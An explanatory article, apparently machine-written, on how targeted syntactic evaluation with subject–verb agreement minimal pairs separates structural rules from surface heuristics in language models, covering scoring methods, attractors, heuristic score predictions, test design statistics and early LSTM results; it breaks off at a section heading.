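# How agreement tests separate syntactic rules from surface heuristics in language models

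## Subject–verb agreement and how a language model is tested on it

In English, a present-tense verb has one form for a singular subject and another for a plural one, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". Linguists call this subject–verb number agreement. Over the past decade it has become a standard test for language models, which assign probabilities to words in context and so to whole sentences. Agreement is a useful test because the right verb form depends on which noun is the subject, which depends on how the words group into phrases. A model that picks the right form may have learned something about this grouping from its training text. It may also rely on a simpler cue, such as whether the last noun before the verb is singular or plural, which gives the right answer most of the time. Many studies of agreement in language models are designed to distinguish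 these two possibilities.

### The rule, the head noun and the attractor

In *Broken Agreement*, a psychological study of speakers' agreement mistakes, Bock and Miller (1991) explain that following the rule requires knowing how nouns and verbs mark number, how to tell whether a subject is singular or plural, and how to find a verb's subject. Except for "be", English verbs show number only in the third person of the present tense ("the boy runs", "the boys run"); "be" also shows it in the past. "The keys vanished" is therefore useless as a test sentence, because "vanished" fits both "key" and "keys". Nearly all nouns show their number, but "salmon" looks the same in singular and plural, and "team" can take a plural verb in British English.

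In "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the subject is "the key to the cabinets", and its head noun, "key", determines the number of the verb. "Cabinets" is next to the verb but doesn't affect it, because it belongs to the phrase "to the cabinets", which only describes the key. An attractor is a noun between the head noun and the verb whose number differs from the head noun's. "Cabinets" is an attractor in this sentence, but not in "the keys to the cabinets are on the table", where "keys" is also plural. A sentence can have several attractors. Baroni (2022), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, gives the example "the kid near the toys in the boxes is tired", where the plural nouns "toys" and "boxes" come between "kid" and "is".

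The design comes from psycholinguistics. Bock and Miller had students listen to sentence openings such as "the key to the cabinets" and complete them aloud, to see whether a mismatch in number between the two nouns would lead to the wrong verb form. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) applied the idea to neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. Researchers now use the term "targeted syntactic evaluation" for testing a language model on sentences chosen to isolate one grammatical rule. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a test collection covering many languages, traces the approach to Linzen and colleagues.

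### From probabilities to minimal pairs

A language model takes the opening words of a sentence and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) illustrates the training with the sentence "the children went outside to play". Training adjusts the model to make "play" as probable as possible after the first five words. The model is given no labels for subjects or plurals. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that the most common kind of language model today learns from this next-word task and uses a network design called the Transformer.

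The probability of a whole sentence follows from those of its words. One multiplies them, each taken in the context of everything to its left:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The probability a language model assigns to "the author laughs" is the probability of "the" at the start, times that of "author" after "the", times that of "laughs" after "the author". In practice, researchers add the logarithms of these probabilities, which ranks sentences in the same order. The model computes probabilities for tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.

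A sentence's probability does not measure its grammaticality, however. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, report that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People on Earth write about one moon far more often than about several. Hu and colleagues put the point formally. Let m be the message a writer wants to convey, and let g be 1 if the writer puts it into words according to the grammar and 0 if an error slips in. The probability of a word string s is then a sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

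P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

A rare message has a small P(m), and that can easily outweigh whatever the string gains from being grammatical.

The solution is to keep the meaning constant. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, one acceptable and one not. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) starts with "the author laughs" and "the author laugh". If text about laughing authors is rare, that lowers the probability of both sentences alike, so the remaining difference should mostly reflect the grammar. This pair varies the verb, whereas the two moon sentences vary the noun and therefore the number of moons, a change in meaning that a tester wants to avoid.

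Leivada and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues quote, object to testing models on minimal pairs because people can judge a sentence without having a second one to compare it with. They argue that if probability reflects grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Marvin and Linzen had already pointed out that no cut-off can do this, because a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences and some of them must have probabilities below any cut-off. To see how well the two groups separate in practice, Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences from five datasets and tested several probability scores, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. No score rose above 0.75. The same two models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in roughly 80% of minimal pairs. These results are a good reason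 to compare sentences within pairs, but they don't refute the observation that people can judge a sentence without a pair.

Hu and colleagues advise against testing a model by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" would have the same underlying knowledge of sentence structure but be unable to answer.

### Two ways of scoring a pair

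Jia (2019), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, a blog post about a research paper of the same title, sets out both scoring methods for "the keys to the cabinet". Prefix scoring stops just before the verb and compares the two verb forms. The model passes if

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

Whole-sentence scoring adds the rest of the sentence, here "on the table", and compares the probabilities of the two versions. The model passes if the version with "are" is more probable than the version with "is".

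For a model that reads from left to right, a little algebra shows how the methods relate. The words before the verb are the same in both sentences, so their contribution cancels, and the difference between the two log probabilities comes to

[log P(are | prefix) − log P(is | prefix)] + [log P(rest | prefix, are) − log P(rest | prefix, is)]

where "prefix" stands for the words before the verb and "rest" for the words after it. Prefix scoring looks at the left-hand bracket alone. Suppose a model slightly favours "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", but finds "on the table" a good deal more probable after "are". It then fails the item under prefix scoring and passes it under whole-sentence scoring. Jia gives an argument for each: whole sentences put a model on an equal footing with a parser, which sees everything at once, whereas a model that generates text from left to right has to choose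 its verb before the later words exist.

Marvin and Linzen explain that prefix scoring works only if the error is in a single word and the words to its left contain everything needed to recognise it. Agreement normally meets both conditions, but other rules do not. For example, "no students have ever lived here" is acceptable and "most students have ever lived here" is not, but the sentences differ only in their first word, before "ever" appears. Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences so that they could use one method for several rules. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compares "is good" with "are good" as continuations of "the teacher", which is equivalent to whole-sentence scoring because the probability of the shared opening cancels out. Under all of these methods, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the acceptable member gets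 the higher probability, and random guessing gives 50%.

The tester also has to decide which verbs to compare. Linzen and colleagues compared the singular and plural forms of the verb in the original sentence. They considered comparing the total probability of all singular verbs with that of all plural verbs, but worried about words that can be more than one part of speech ("lands" is a verb and also a plural noun). *Beyond Patching* (2026) does use totals, over about 1,100 verb pairs. The result also depends on how the verbs are weighted. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) reports that models still struggle when every verb in a large set counts equally, because they often go wrong on verbs that are improbable in the context. The same models do well when each verb is weighted by the probability the model gives it. Equal weighting helps show whether the rule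 is general, while weighting by probability helps show how often a model would actually write a wrong verb.

The term "minimal pair" has two uses. In targeted syntactic evaluation, a minimal pair always has one unacceptable member. Researchers who look inside a network for the components that compute agreement often build pairs in which the subject changes. *Beyond Patching* pairs "the song the ministers admire" with "the songs the ministers admire", and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses "minimal pairs" for items that differ only in the number of the subject. Both sentence openings are grammatical but call for different verbs, and researchers study what changes inside the network between them.

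### Two procedures that can give the same answer

A model may choose the correct verb form by quite different procedures. A structural rule groups the words before the verb into phrases, identifies the phrase that is the verb's subject, finds the head noun of that phrase and copies its number to the verb. A surface heuristic picks the verb form from word order, counts or frequencies without finding the subject. The best known is the nearest-noun heuristic, which copies the number of the last noun before the verb.

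In "the key is on the table", the structural rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "the key". The heuristic makes it agree with the nearest preceding noun, which is also "key", so both give a singular verb. In "the keys to the cabinets are on the table", the rule uses "keys" and the heuristic uses "cabinets", but both nouns are plural, so both give "are". A model that passes these two items could be following either procedure. The procedures give different answers only when the two nouns differ in number, as in "the key to the cabinets", where the rule gives "is" and the heuristic gives "are".

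Baroni describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni that shows the problem in a simple case. They trained several kinds of network on just four examples, in which a string of letters goes in and a single letter comes out: aabaa gives b, bbabb gives a, aaaaa gives a, and bbbbb gives b. "Take the middle letter" and "take the third letter" both fit all four, so the training examples can't reveal which rule a network has learned. They then tested the networks on longer strings such as aaabaaa, whose middle letter is b and whose third letter is a. Two kinds of network, including the Transformer, showed a strong preference for the middle letter, and two others for the third.

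A wrong verb is also ambiguous, because a model can identify the right subject and apply the structural rule correctly but misjudge whether that subject is singular or plural. Linzen and colleagues found errors that seemed to have this cause, with subjects such as "aircraft", which has the same form in the singular and plural.

### Why accuracy on ordinary text says little

Everyday sentences mostly resemble the ones on which both procedures agree. Linzen and colleagues drew their test material from the English Wikipedia, and Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, gives the proportions: 95% of the subject–verb dependencies had no attractor and only 0.25% had three or more. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, the paper that Jia discusses, list the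 counts for the 1,211,080 test sentences:

| Attractors | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146,330 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 52,599 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 9,380 | 0.77% |
| 3 | 2,051 | 0.17% |
| 4 | 561 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 159 | 0.01% |

When a sentence has no attractor, the last noun before the verb is either the head noun or a noun of the same number. The nearest-noun heuristic therefore gets at least about 95% of ordinary sentences right without identifying the subject. It can also be right by luck when an attractor is present. In "the roses in the vase by the chairs are red", an example from Linzen and colleagues, "vase" is an attractor, but the last noun is "chairs", so the heuristic correctly chooses the plural verb. Because 68% of the subjects in the corpus are singular, even a model that always chose the singular verb would be right about two-thirds of the time.

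Sentences with three or more attractors are so rare that a model could get all of them wrong and still score 99.8% on this test set if it got the others right. Test builders therefore choose how many sentences to include with each number of attractors. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses 700 sentence pairs for each number from zero to three, so three quarters of its items contain at least one attractor, compared with about one in twenty on Wikipedia.

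Language models are usually judged by how well they predict the words of unseen text on average. This measure is even less informative, because agreement is only a small part of predicting words. Linzen cites a comparison by Tran and colleagues between a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, and an attention network, which can look back at all the earlier words directly. The attention network predicted words better on average but made three times as many errors on dependencies with four attractors.

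## What each candidate algorithm predicts on each type of sentence

An agreement test can distinguish two procedures only on sentences where they produce different verb forms. Before testing a model, it therefore helps to list the procedures it might follow and work out which verb form each predicts. The structural rule and the nearest-noun heuristic are only two of the candidates.

### The candidates

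Each candidate takes the words before the verb as input and returns "singular" or "plural". The last one on the list also takes the identity of the verb as input.

- Structural rule: find the verb's subject and copy the number of its head noun.
- Nearest noun: copy the number of the last noun before the verb.
- First noun: copy the number of the first noun in the sentence.
- Majority number: count the singular and plural nouns and present-tense verbs so far and choose the more common number. Toss a coin if there is a tie.
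- Plural if any noun is plural: choose the plural if there is at least one plural noun before the verb, and otherwise the singular.
- Always singular: ignore the sentence and choose the singular.
- More frequent verb form: choose whichever form of the verb is more common in the training text, regardless of what comes before it.

Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, call the first three AGREE-SUBJECT, AGREE-RECENT and AGREE-FIRST. Other papers call the structural rule "hierarchical" and the nearest-noun heuristic "linear". Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, defined first-noun, last-noun and majority-number heuristics for a French test in which a past participle agrees with its object, and noted that these also apply to other kinds of agreement. Marvin and Linzen suggested that a model might prefer singular verbs because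 they are more frequent, or might choose a plural verb whenever a sentence has several nouns, which gives the correct verb in "the farmer and the parent smile".

A test item is diagnostic for two algorithms if they give different answers on it, and convergent if they give the same answer. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) includes the sentences "a girl with a hat walks" and "girls with a hat walk". For the structural rule and the nearest-noun heuristic, the first sentence is convergent and the second is diagnostic. However, the second is convergent for the structural rule and the first-noun heuristic, because its first noun is also its subject.

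The same distinction applies to training text. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on sentences consistent with both a hierarchical and a linear rule to see which they would adopt. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) uses a similar design, training on sentences in which the subject and the latest noun have the same number and testing on sentences in which they differ. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) treats sentences with a mismatched noun between subject and verb as positive evidence for the structural rule, and removes them from the training text in some experiments.

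### The sentence types and the four number combinations

Marvin and Linzen built their sentences from templates, which are fixed sequences of word slots that a program fills from word lists. The simplest template has three slots, for "the", a noun such as "author" or "pilot", and a verb such as "laughs" or "smiles". The program generates every combination. Their suite has ten types of agreement sentence:

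- Simple: "the author laughs".
- In a sentential complement, which is a full clause that serves as the object of another verb: "the bankers knew the officer smiles".
- In short and long coordination, where two verbs share a subject: "the senator smiles and laughs", or "the manager writes in a journal every day and likes to watch television shows".
- Across a prepositional phrase: "the farmer near the parents smiles".
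- Across a subject relative clause, in which the head noun is the subject of the inner verb: "the officers that love the skater smile".
- Across an object relative clause, in which the head noun is the object of the inner verb: "the farmer that the parents love swims". Here the test is on "swims". There is one version with "that" and one without.
- Inside an object relative clause. The sentences are the same, but the test is on "love". Again there is a version with "that" and one without.

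When a sentence has two nouns that could control the verb, Marvin and Linzen include all four combinations of singular and plural. For the prepositional phrase, the candidates choose as follows:

| Words before the verb | Correct form | Nearest noun | First noun | Plural if any plural | Always singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the farmer near the parent | smiles | smiles | smiles | smiles | smiles |
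| the farmer near the parents | smiles | smile | smiles | smile | smiles |
| the farmers near the parent | smile | smiles | smile | smile | smiles |
| the farmers near the parents | smile | smile | smile | smile | smiles |

If the four combinations are equally common, the nearest-noun heuristic scores 50%, the first-noun heuristic 100%, and "plural if any noun is plural" 75%. "Always singular" also scores 50%, but it fails on different rows from the nearest-noun heuristic, so a researcher can tell the two apart by breaking the scores down by row, but not from the average alone.

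### Predicted scores for the whole suite

The next table extends this calculation to all ten types. The scores are original calculations from the definitions above and Marvin and Linzen's published templates and word lists, not experimental results. The calculations treat multi-word nouns such as "security guard" and multi-word prepositions such as "in front of" as single words, and assume that singular and plural nouns are equally common in each position that varies.

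| Sentence type | Structural rule | Nearest noun | First noun | Majority number | Plural if any plural | Always singular, or more frequent form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Short coordination | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Long coordination | 100% | 50% | 100% | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 100% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
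| Across a subject relative | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Across an object relative (two types) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| In a sentential complement | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Inside an object relative (two types) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Average of the ten types | 100% | 75% | 85% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 50% |

On sentence types with two competing nouns, the first-noun and nearest-noun scores depend on which noun is the verb's subject. When a phrase or relative clause follows the subject, the subject is the first noun, so the first-noun heuristic is always right and the nearest-noun heuristic is right only when the two nouns match in number. In a sentential complement or inside an object relative, the subject is the second noun, and the scores reverse. "Plural if any noun is plural" scores 75% in both cases because it fails only when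 the subject is singular and the other noun is plural, which is one of four possible combinations.

The majority-number heuristic varies more because it also counts verbs. In "the officers that love the skater", the verb in the relative clause agrees with the head noun, so plural forms outnumber singular ones two to one and the heuristic predicts the right number. In "the farmer that the parents love", that verb agrees with the other noun, so the heuristic predicts the wrong number. A prepositional phrase has no verb, so one singular and one plural noun produce a tie. The long coordinations use five different opening verb phrases, and only "the authors write in a journal every day" produces a tie, which accounts for the 95%.

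The "always singular" and "more frequent verb form" algorithms score 50% on every sentence type because each verb in the suite appears equally often with singular and plural subjects. This balance is useful because "always singular" does better than chance on ordinary text.

A wrong procedure can also use some syntax. Linzen and colleagues mention one possible strategy, which is to make the verb agree with the most recent subject. This is not a surface heuristic, because it requires recognising subjects. In "the officers that love the skater", the most recent subject is "officers", because "skater" is an object, so the strategy gives the right answer. In "the farmer that the parents love", the most recent subject is "parents", so the strategy fails whenever the two nouns differ in number. Its accuracy averages 90% across the ten sentence types and drops to 50% only on the two that test the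 verb across an object relative. A model could therefore do well on most of the suite by recognising subjects, even if it could not match a subject with its own verb.

### A combined heuristic that passes every type

None of the single heuristics passes all ten types, so comparing scores across types can rule each of them out. Marvin and Linzen use this reasoning to conclude from high scores on sentential complements that their networks do not simply take the first noun as the subject. But a model may use different heuristics in different sentences. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) raises the possibility that models learn more specific rules or increasingly complex heuristics instead of fully general rules.

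It is easy to construct such a heuristic for this suite. The one below, the checks on it and the lookup-table argument that follows are original constructions and not findings from the literature. To choose a verb form, use the first noun if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The word just before the verb is another verb.
2. The word just before the verb is "and".
3. There is a preposition earlier in the sentence.
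4. There is a "that" earlier in the sentence, with a verb somewhere after it.

If none of them holds, use the nearest noun. The procedure has to recognise nouns, verbs and prepositions, but it never groups words into phrases or identifies a subject. It handles the ten types as follows:

| Sentence type | Words before the verb | Condition that holds | Noun used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the author | none | author (nearest) |
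| Sentential complement | the bankers knew the officer | none | officer (nearest) |
| Short coordination | the senator smiles and | 2 | senator (first) |
| Long coordination | the author knows many different foreign languages and | 2 | author (first) |
| Across a prepositional phrase | the farmer near the parents | 3 | farmer (first) |
| Across a subject relative | the officers that love the skater | 4 | officers (first) |
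| Across an object relative | the farmer that the parents love | 1 and 4 | farmer (first) |
| The same without "that" | the farmer the parents love | 1 | farmer (first) |
| Inside an object relative | the farmer that the parents | none | parents (nearest) |
| The same without "that" | the farmer the parents | none | parents (nearest) |

The heuristic selects the head noun every time, so it scores 100% for every combination of singular and plural. The long coordinations require the condition about "and". Without that condition, the heuristic would use "languages" in "the author knows many different foreign languages and" and choose "enjoy" instead of "enjoys".

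The heuristic fails on slightly different sentences. In "in the gardens the boy smiles", the preposition "in" makes it use "gardens", so it predicts "smile". In "the bankers near the park knew the officer smiles", "near" makes it use "bankers", and it again predicts "smile". It handles prepositional phrases and sentential complements correctly when they appear separately, but this sentence combines them. The heuristic also fails on "the bankers knew the officer laughs and smiles", which combines a sentential complement with a coordination.

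Linzen and colleagues tested a network trained to predict the number of the next verb on the openings "the houses of the man from the office across the street" and "the houses that the man from the office across the street". The next verb should be plural after the first opening, where its subject is "houses", and singular after the second, where its subject is "man". The network predicted a plural verb both times, so it got the second one wrong. The first-noun heuristic makes the same predictions, as does the combined heuristic, because both openings contain prepositions and their first noun is "houses". A single pair of sentences can't show which procedure, if any, the network was following. Linzen and colleagues also observed that the information about being inside a relative clause gradually faded from one unit of the network, which would also explain the error.

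Hobbs and McCoy use sentences such as "by the protectors the trader by the teachers trades", in which the subject, "trader", has one prepositional phrase before it and another after it. When both phrases contain nouns of the opposite number, the first-noun, nearest-noun, majority and combined heuristics all predict the wrong verb. This design is better than putting a prepositional phrase on only one side of the subject, which always leaves either the first noun or the nearest noun as a correct shortcut. It still allows another shortcut, because the subject is always the second of three nouns.

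### Why a lookup table can pass any fixed set of templates

The combined heuristic could be extended to cover each sentence that breaks it. For example, adding a condition that uses the second noun when the sentence starts with a preposition would fix "in the gardens the boy smiles" and "by the protectors the trader by the teachers trades". Hobbs and McCoy generate their training text from four templates, which differ only in whether a prepositional phrase comes before the subject, after it, in both places or in neither. A two-line rule that uses the second noun if the first word is a preposition, and the first noun otherwise, covers all four.

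The same is possible for any suite of this kind. Marvin and Linzen describe their templates as non-recursive grammars, which means that no type of phrase can contain another phrase of its own type. Expanding such a grammar always comes to an end, so it yields a finite number of word-class sequences, such as "determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun". For each sequence, one can write down the position of the noun that controls the verb:

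| Word classes before the verb | Position of the noun to copy |
|---|---|
| determiner, noun | first noun |
| determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun | first noun |
| determiner, noun, "that", determiner, noun | second noun |
| determiner, noun, "that", determiner, noun, verb | first noun |

The full table for the agreement part of the suite has only fifteen rows: one for each of eight sentence types, two for short coordinations (since the first verb phrase can be "smiles" or "is tall") and five for long coordinations. A program that identifies the word classes, looks up their sequence in the table and makes the verb agree in number with the listed noun will score 100%.

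The table works only if openings with the same word classes never require the verb to agree with different nouns. "The bankers knew the officer" and "the bankers told the story" both consist of a determiner, a noun, a verb, a determiner and a noun. In "the bankers knew the officer smiles", the final verb agrees with the second noun. In "the bankers told the story smile", "told the story" describes the bankers, so the final verb agrees with the first noun. To handle both, the table needs finer word classes that distinguish "knew" from "told". Finer classes make the table longer, but it stays finite as long as the word lists are finite.

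The rule that people follow has no such limit. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) points out that it applies to arbitrarily recursive structures. One can add a prepositional phrase to "the key to the cabinet", then another, and continue indefinitely, and each addition produces a sequence that needs a new row. A finite table will eventually fail, but a finite test may never reach that point. Recursion isn't sufficient by itself either: the first-noun heuristic handles any number of prepositional phrases after the head noun. (Deeply nested clauses are a more complicated case.)

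A model could in principle score perfectly on a fixed set of templates by using a lookup table instead of a structural rule, but this does not show that any model does so. A language model is not trained on the test suite, so it would have to learn the table's fifteen rows from ordinary text, which may be no easier than learning the rule. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) take a similar position on simple word-order rules that they wrote by hand for two template-based benchmarks. They do not claim that models have learned such rules, but they consider the possibility difficult to rule out. They found that in the agreement sentences of BLiMP, a widely used collection of English minimal pairs, the noun controlling the verb is always the first noun. A table for those sentences would pick the first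 noun in every row, and ordinary text gives plenty of support for that choice.

### Measuring how well a test separates two algorithms

The number of diagnostic items in a test determines how well it can separate two algorithms. For a given pair of algorithms and a given test, let the discriminating power d be the share of items on which the two algorithms give different answers. This measure and the calculations below are again original, but they use standard statistics. The structural rule and the nearest-noun heuristic have a d of at most about 0.05 on Wikipedia text, because only about 5% of the sentences contain an attractor. The same pair has a d of 0.5 on the items in Marvin and Linzen's suite that test agreement across a prepositional phrase. The structural rule and the combined heuristic have a d of 0 on the whole suite.

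The accuracies of two algorithms can differ by at most d, the share of items on which the algorithms disagree. On convergent items, both are right or both are wrong, so these items don't affect the difference. On a diagnostic item, exactly one is right, because there are only two verb forms to choose from. If algorithm A alone is right on a share a of all items, and algorithm B alone on a share b, then a + b = d and A's accuracy minus B's is a − b. The gap reaches d only if the same algorithm is right on every diagnostic item, as the structural rule is. Two algorithms can also be equally accurate and still disagree often. In a test with equal numbers of prepositional-phrase sentences and sentential complements, the first-noun and nearest-noun heuristics each score 75% but disagree on half the items.

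Some heuristics that look different make identical predictions on a given test. Li and colleagues also define a heuristic that copies the number of the last word marked for number, whatever its part of speech. If nouns and present-tense verbs count as marked, this heuristic gives the same answer as the nearest-noun heuristic on every agreement item in Marvin and Linzen's suite. For example, in "the farmer that the parents love", the last marked word is "love" and the nearest noun is "parents", and both are plural. Because d is 0, adding more items of these types would never distinguish the two heuristics.

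An experiment that did not test grammatical agreement shows how much it can help to choose items on which models disagree. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and checked how well nine language models predicted their choices. With randomly paired sentences from Reddit, the models mostly preferred the same sentence and did not differ significantly in accuracy. The researchers then searched the same kind of text for pairs on which two models strongly disagreed. For example, GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, preferred the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair. On pairs like this,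 many of the models differed significantly in accuracy.

### How much evidence a hundred items provide

Models make mistakes, so a single answer that differs from an algorithm's prediction doesn't rule that algorithm out. Suppose a model follows either algorithm A or algorithm B, but on each item gives the opposite answer at random with probability e. We can then compare how probable the model's answers are if it follows A and if it follows B.

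On a convergent item, the answer is equally probable under both, so it provides no evidence. If the model gives A's answer on a diagnostic item, that answer has probability 1 − e under A and e under B. The logarithm of the ratio is ln((1 − e)/e), in favour of A. If the model gives B's answer, the evidence has the same size but favours B. When the model really follows A, it gives A's answer with probability 1 − e and B's with probability e, so the average evidence from a diagnostic item is

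(1 − e) ln((1 − e)/e) − e ln((1 − e)/e) = (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e)

Since only a share d of the items are diagnostic, the expected log-likelihood ratio per item is

d (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e)

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. With e = 0.1, each diagnostic item contributes 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. A test of 100 items gives the following totals:

| Discriminating power d | Diagnostic items | Expected evidence | As a likelihood ratio |
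|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 8.8 nats | about 6,600 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 88 nats | about 10³⁸ to 1 |

The ratio of 6,600 to 1 depends on just five answers. If three or more of them are errors, the evidence will favour the wrong algorithm, and the chance of that is a little under 1%. With 50 diagnostic items, this risk is negligible. At a higher error rate of e = 0.3, a diagnostic item contributes only about 0.34 nats, so a test needs roughly five times as many items for the same expected evidence. Convergent items are useful for estimating e because, where both algorithms are right, a model that follows either of them can only go wrong by making a random error.

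These totals are correct only if the errors are independent, which is rarely plausible for items from the same template. "The author near the guards smiles" and "the pilot near the chefs laughs" test the same structure with different words. A model that has learned a shortcut that works for this structure will probably get both right, and one that mishandles the structure will probably get both wrong, so the second answer adds little information.

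*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same problem for reading tests with several questions about one passage. If the scores within such a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as one observation. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey statistics, due to Kish, for intermediate cases. If each cluster has n items and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent items by a factor of

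1 + ρ(n − 1)

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives an effective sample size. If the correlation is 0.2, for example, the factor for a hundred items from a single template is 20.8, so they count as about 5 independent items. A hundred items spread evenly over ten templates count as about 36. The 88 nats shrink to roughly 4 with one template and 31 with ten. Putting new words into the same template to make more items hardly helps, because at this correlation the template's effective sample size can never exceed 5. The 44,800 sentences that Marvin and Linzen generated to test agreement across a prepositional phrase all have the same basic structure, so they provide far less evidence about the underlying algorithm than 44,800 independent sentences would.

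Standard corrections for clustering don't fully solve the problem with few templates. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual correction, but Marvin and Linzen's suite has only ten types of agreement sentence. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against large-sample error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, including tests whose questions come in clusters. No correction can separate the structural rule from a lookup table that covers every template in the test, because d is 0 for that pair. Separating them requires sentences with a structure missing from the table.

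## Tests on sentences taken from real text

The early tests of agreement in neural networks used sentences that people had written. Linzen and colleagues searched the English Wikipedia for sentences of fewer than 50 words with a present-tense verb, cut each off just before the verb and recorded whether the verb was singular or plural. The shortened sentence is the question and the verb's number is the correct answer, so nobody has to identify the subject. They collected about 1.35 million items and kept 90% of them for testing, because a small test set would contain very few of the rarer constructions.

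They did need a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to find the subjects and count attractors. Marvin and Linzen warn that parsing errors are more likely in more complex sentences. An error can put a sentence in the wrong group, though it doesn't change the recorded answer, which comes from the verb itself. The groups with three or four attractors are the most vulnerable to these errors because they are small and their sentences are complex.

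Most of the networks in this section are recurrent, a design that Transformers have since largely replaced. Their scores are now of historical interest, but newer models' scores are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

### A network trained to predict the verb's number

The main experiment used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains from one word to the next. Linzen and colleagues trained it directly to predict whether a verb was singular or plural from the words before it. The network treated each word as a single symbol, so it had no access to the "-s" on "cabinets", but it still learned which nouns are plural. The researchers replaced all words outside the 10,000 most common with part-of-speech labels that indicate number, which gave the network the number of about 7% of subjects.

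The network was wrong on only 0.83% of the test items. To find out how many items a model could solve from the nouns alone, Linzen and colleagues trained two baselines on the same task with all other words removed. For "the keys to the cabinet", the input was "keys cabinet". One baseline received only common nouns, while the other also received pronouns and proper nouns.

| Test items | Errors, full network | Errors, noun-only baselines |
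|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83% | 4.2% and 4.5% |
| Last noun between subject and verb is an attractor | 5.4% (plural subject), 6.5% (singular subject) | 46.4% and 40% |
| Four attractors, no other nouns in between | 17.6% | up to 84% |

The baselines get more than 95% of all items right, even though their input has no prepositions, verbs or relative pronouns to show how the nouns are related. The evidence about syntax therefore comes from the other two rows, where the nearest-noun heuristic would fail on every item. The full network fails on fewer than one in five of those items, even with four attractors.

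The difficulty came mainly from intervening nouns that differed in number from the subject. Distance alone had little effect. When no noun intervened, accuracy held up well with as many as 15 words between subject and verb. An intervening noun of the same number as the subject raised the error rate only slightly, from 0.4% to 0.7% for singular subjects and from 1% to 1.4% for plural ones.

### What accuracy below chance reveals

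With four attractors, the weaker noun-only baseline was right 16% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This score is more informative than 50% would have been, because a model that scores 50% may be guessing or, on a balanced test, following "always singular" or the nearest-noun heuristic.

The baseline's 16% can't come from guessing, because a guesser's score on a few hundred items will rarely be more than about five points from 50%. Reversing all the baseline's choices would make it right 84% of the time, so its choices must depend on something in the input that favors the wrong answer. Linzen and colleagues likewise conclude that attractors actively misled another network that did worse than chance.

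A short calculation, which is not from their paper, puts a lower limit on how often this happens. Suppose a model follows the attractors on a share h of the items and is right at least half the time on the rest. Its error rate E can then be at most h + (1 − h)/2, so

h ≥ 2E − 1

An error rate of 84% means that the model follows the attractors on at least 68% of the items. At an error rate of 50%, this minimum is zero, so the attractors may have no influence.

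Another possible explanation is a fixed preference for plural verbs, which would also put a model's score below 50% if most of the subjects were singular. Scoring singular and plural subjects separately would reveal such a preference.

### Sentences with few grammatical signposts

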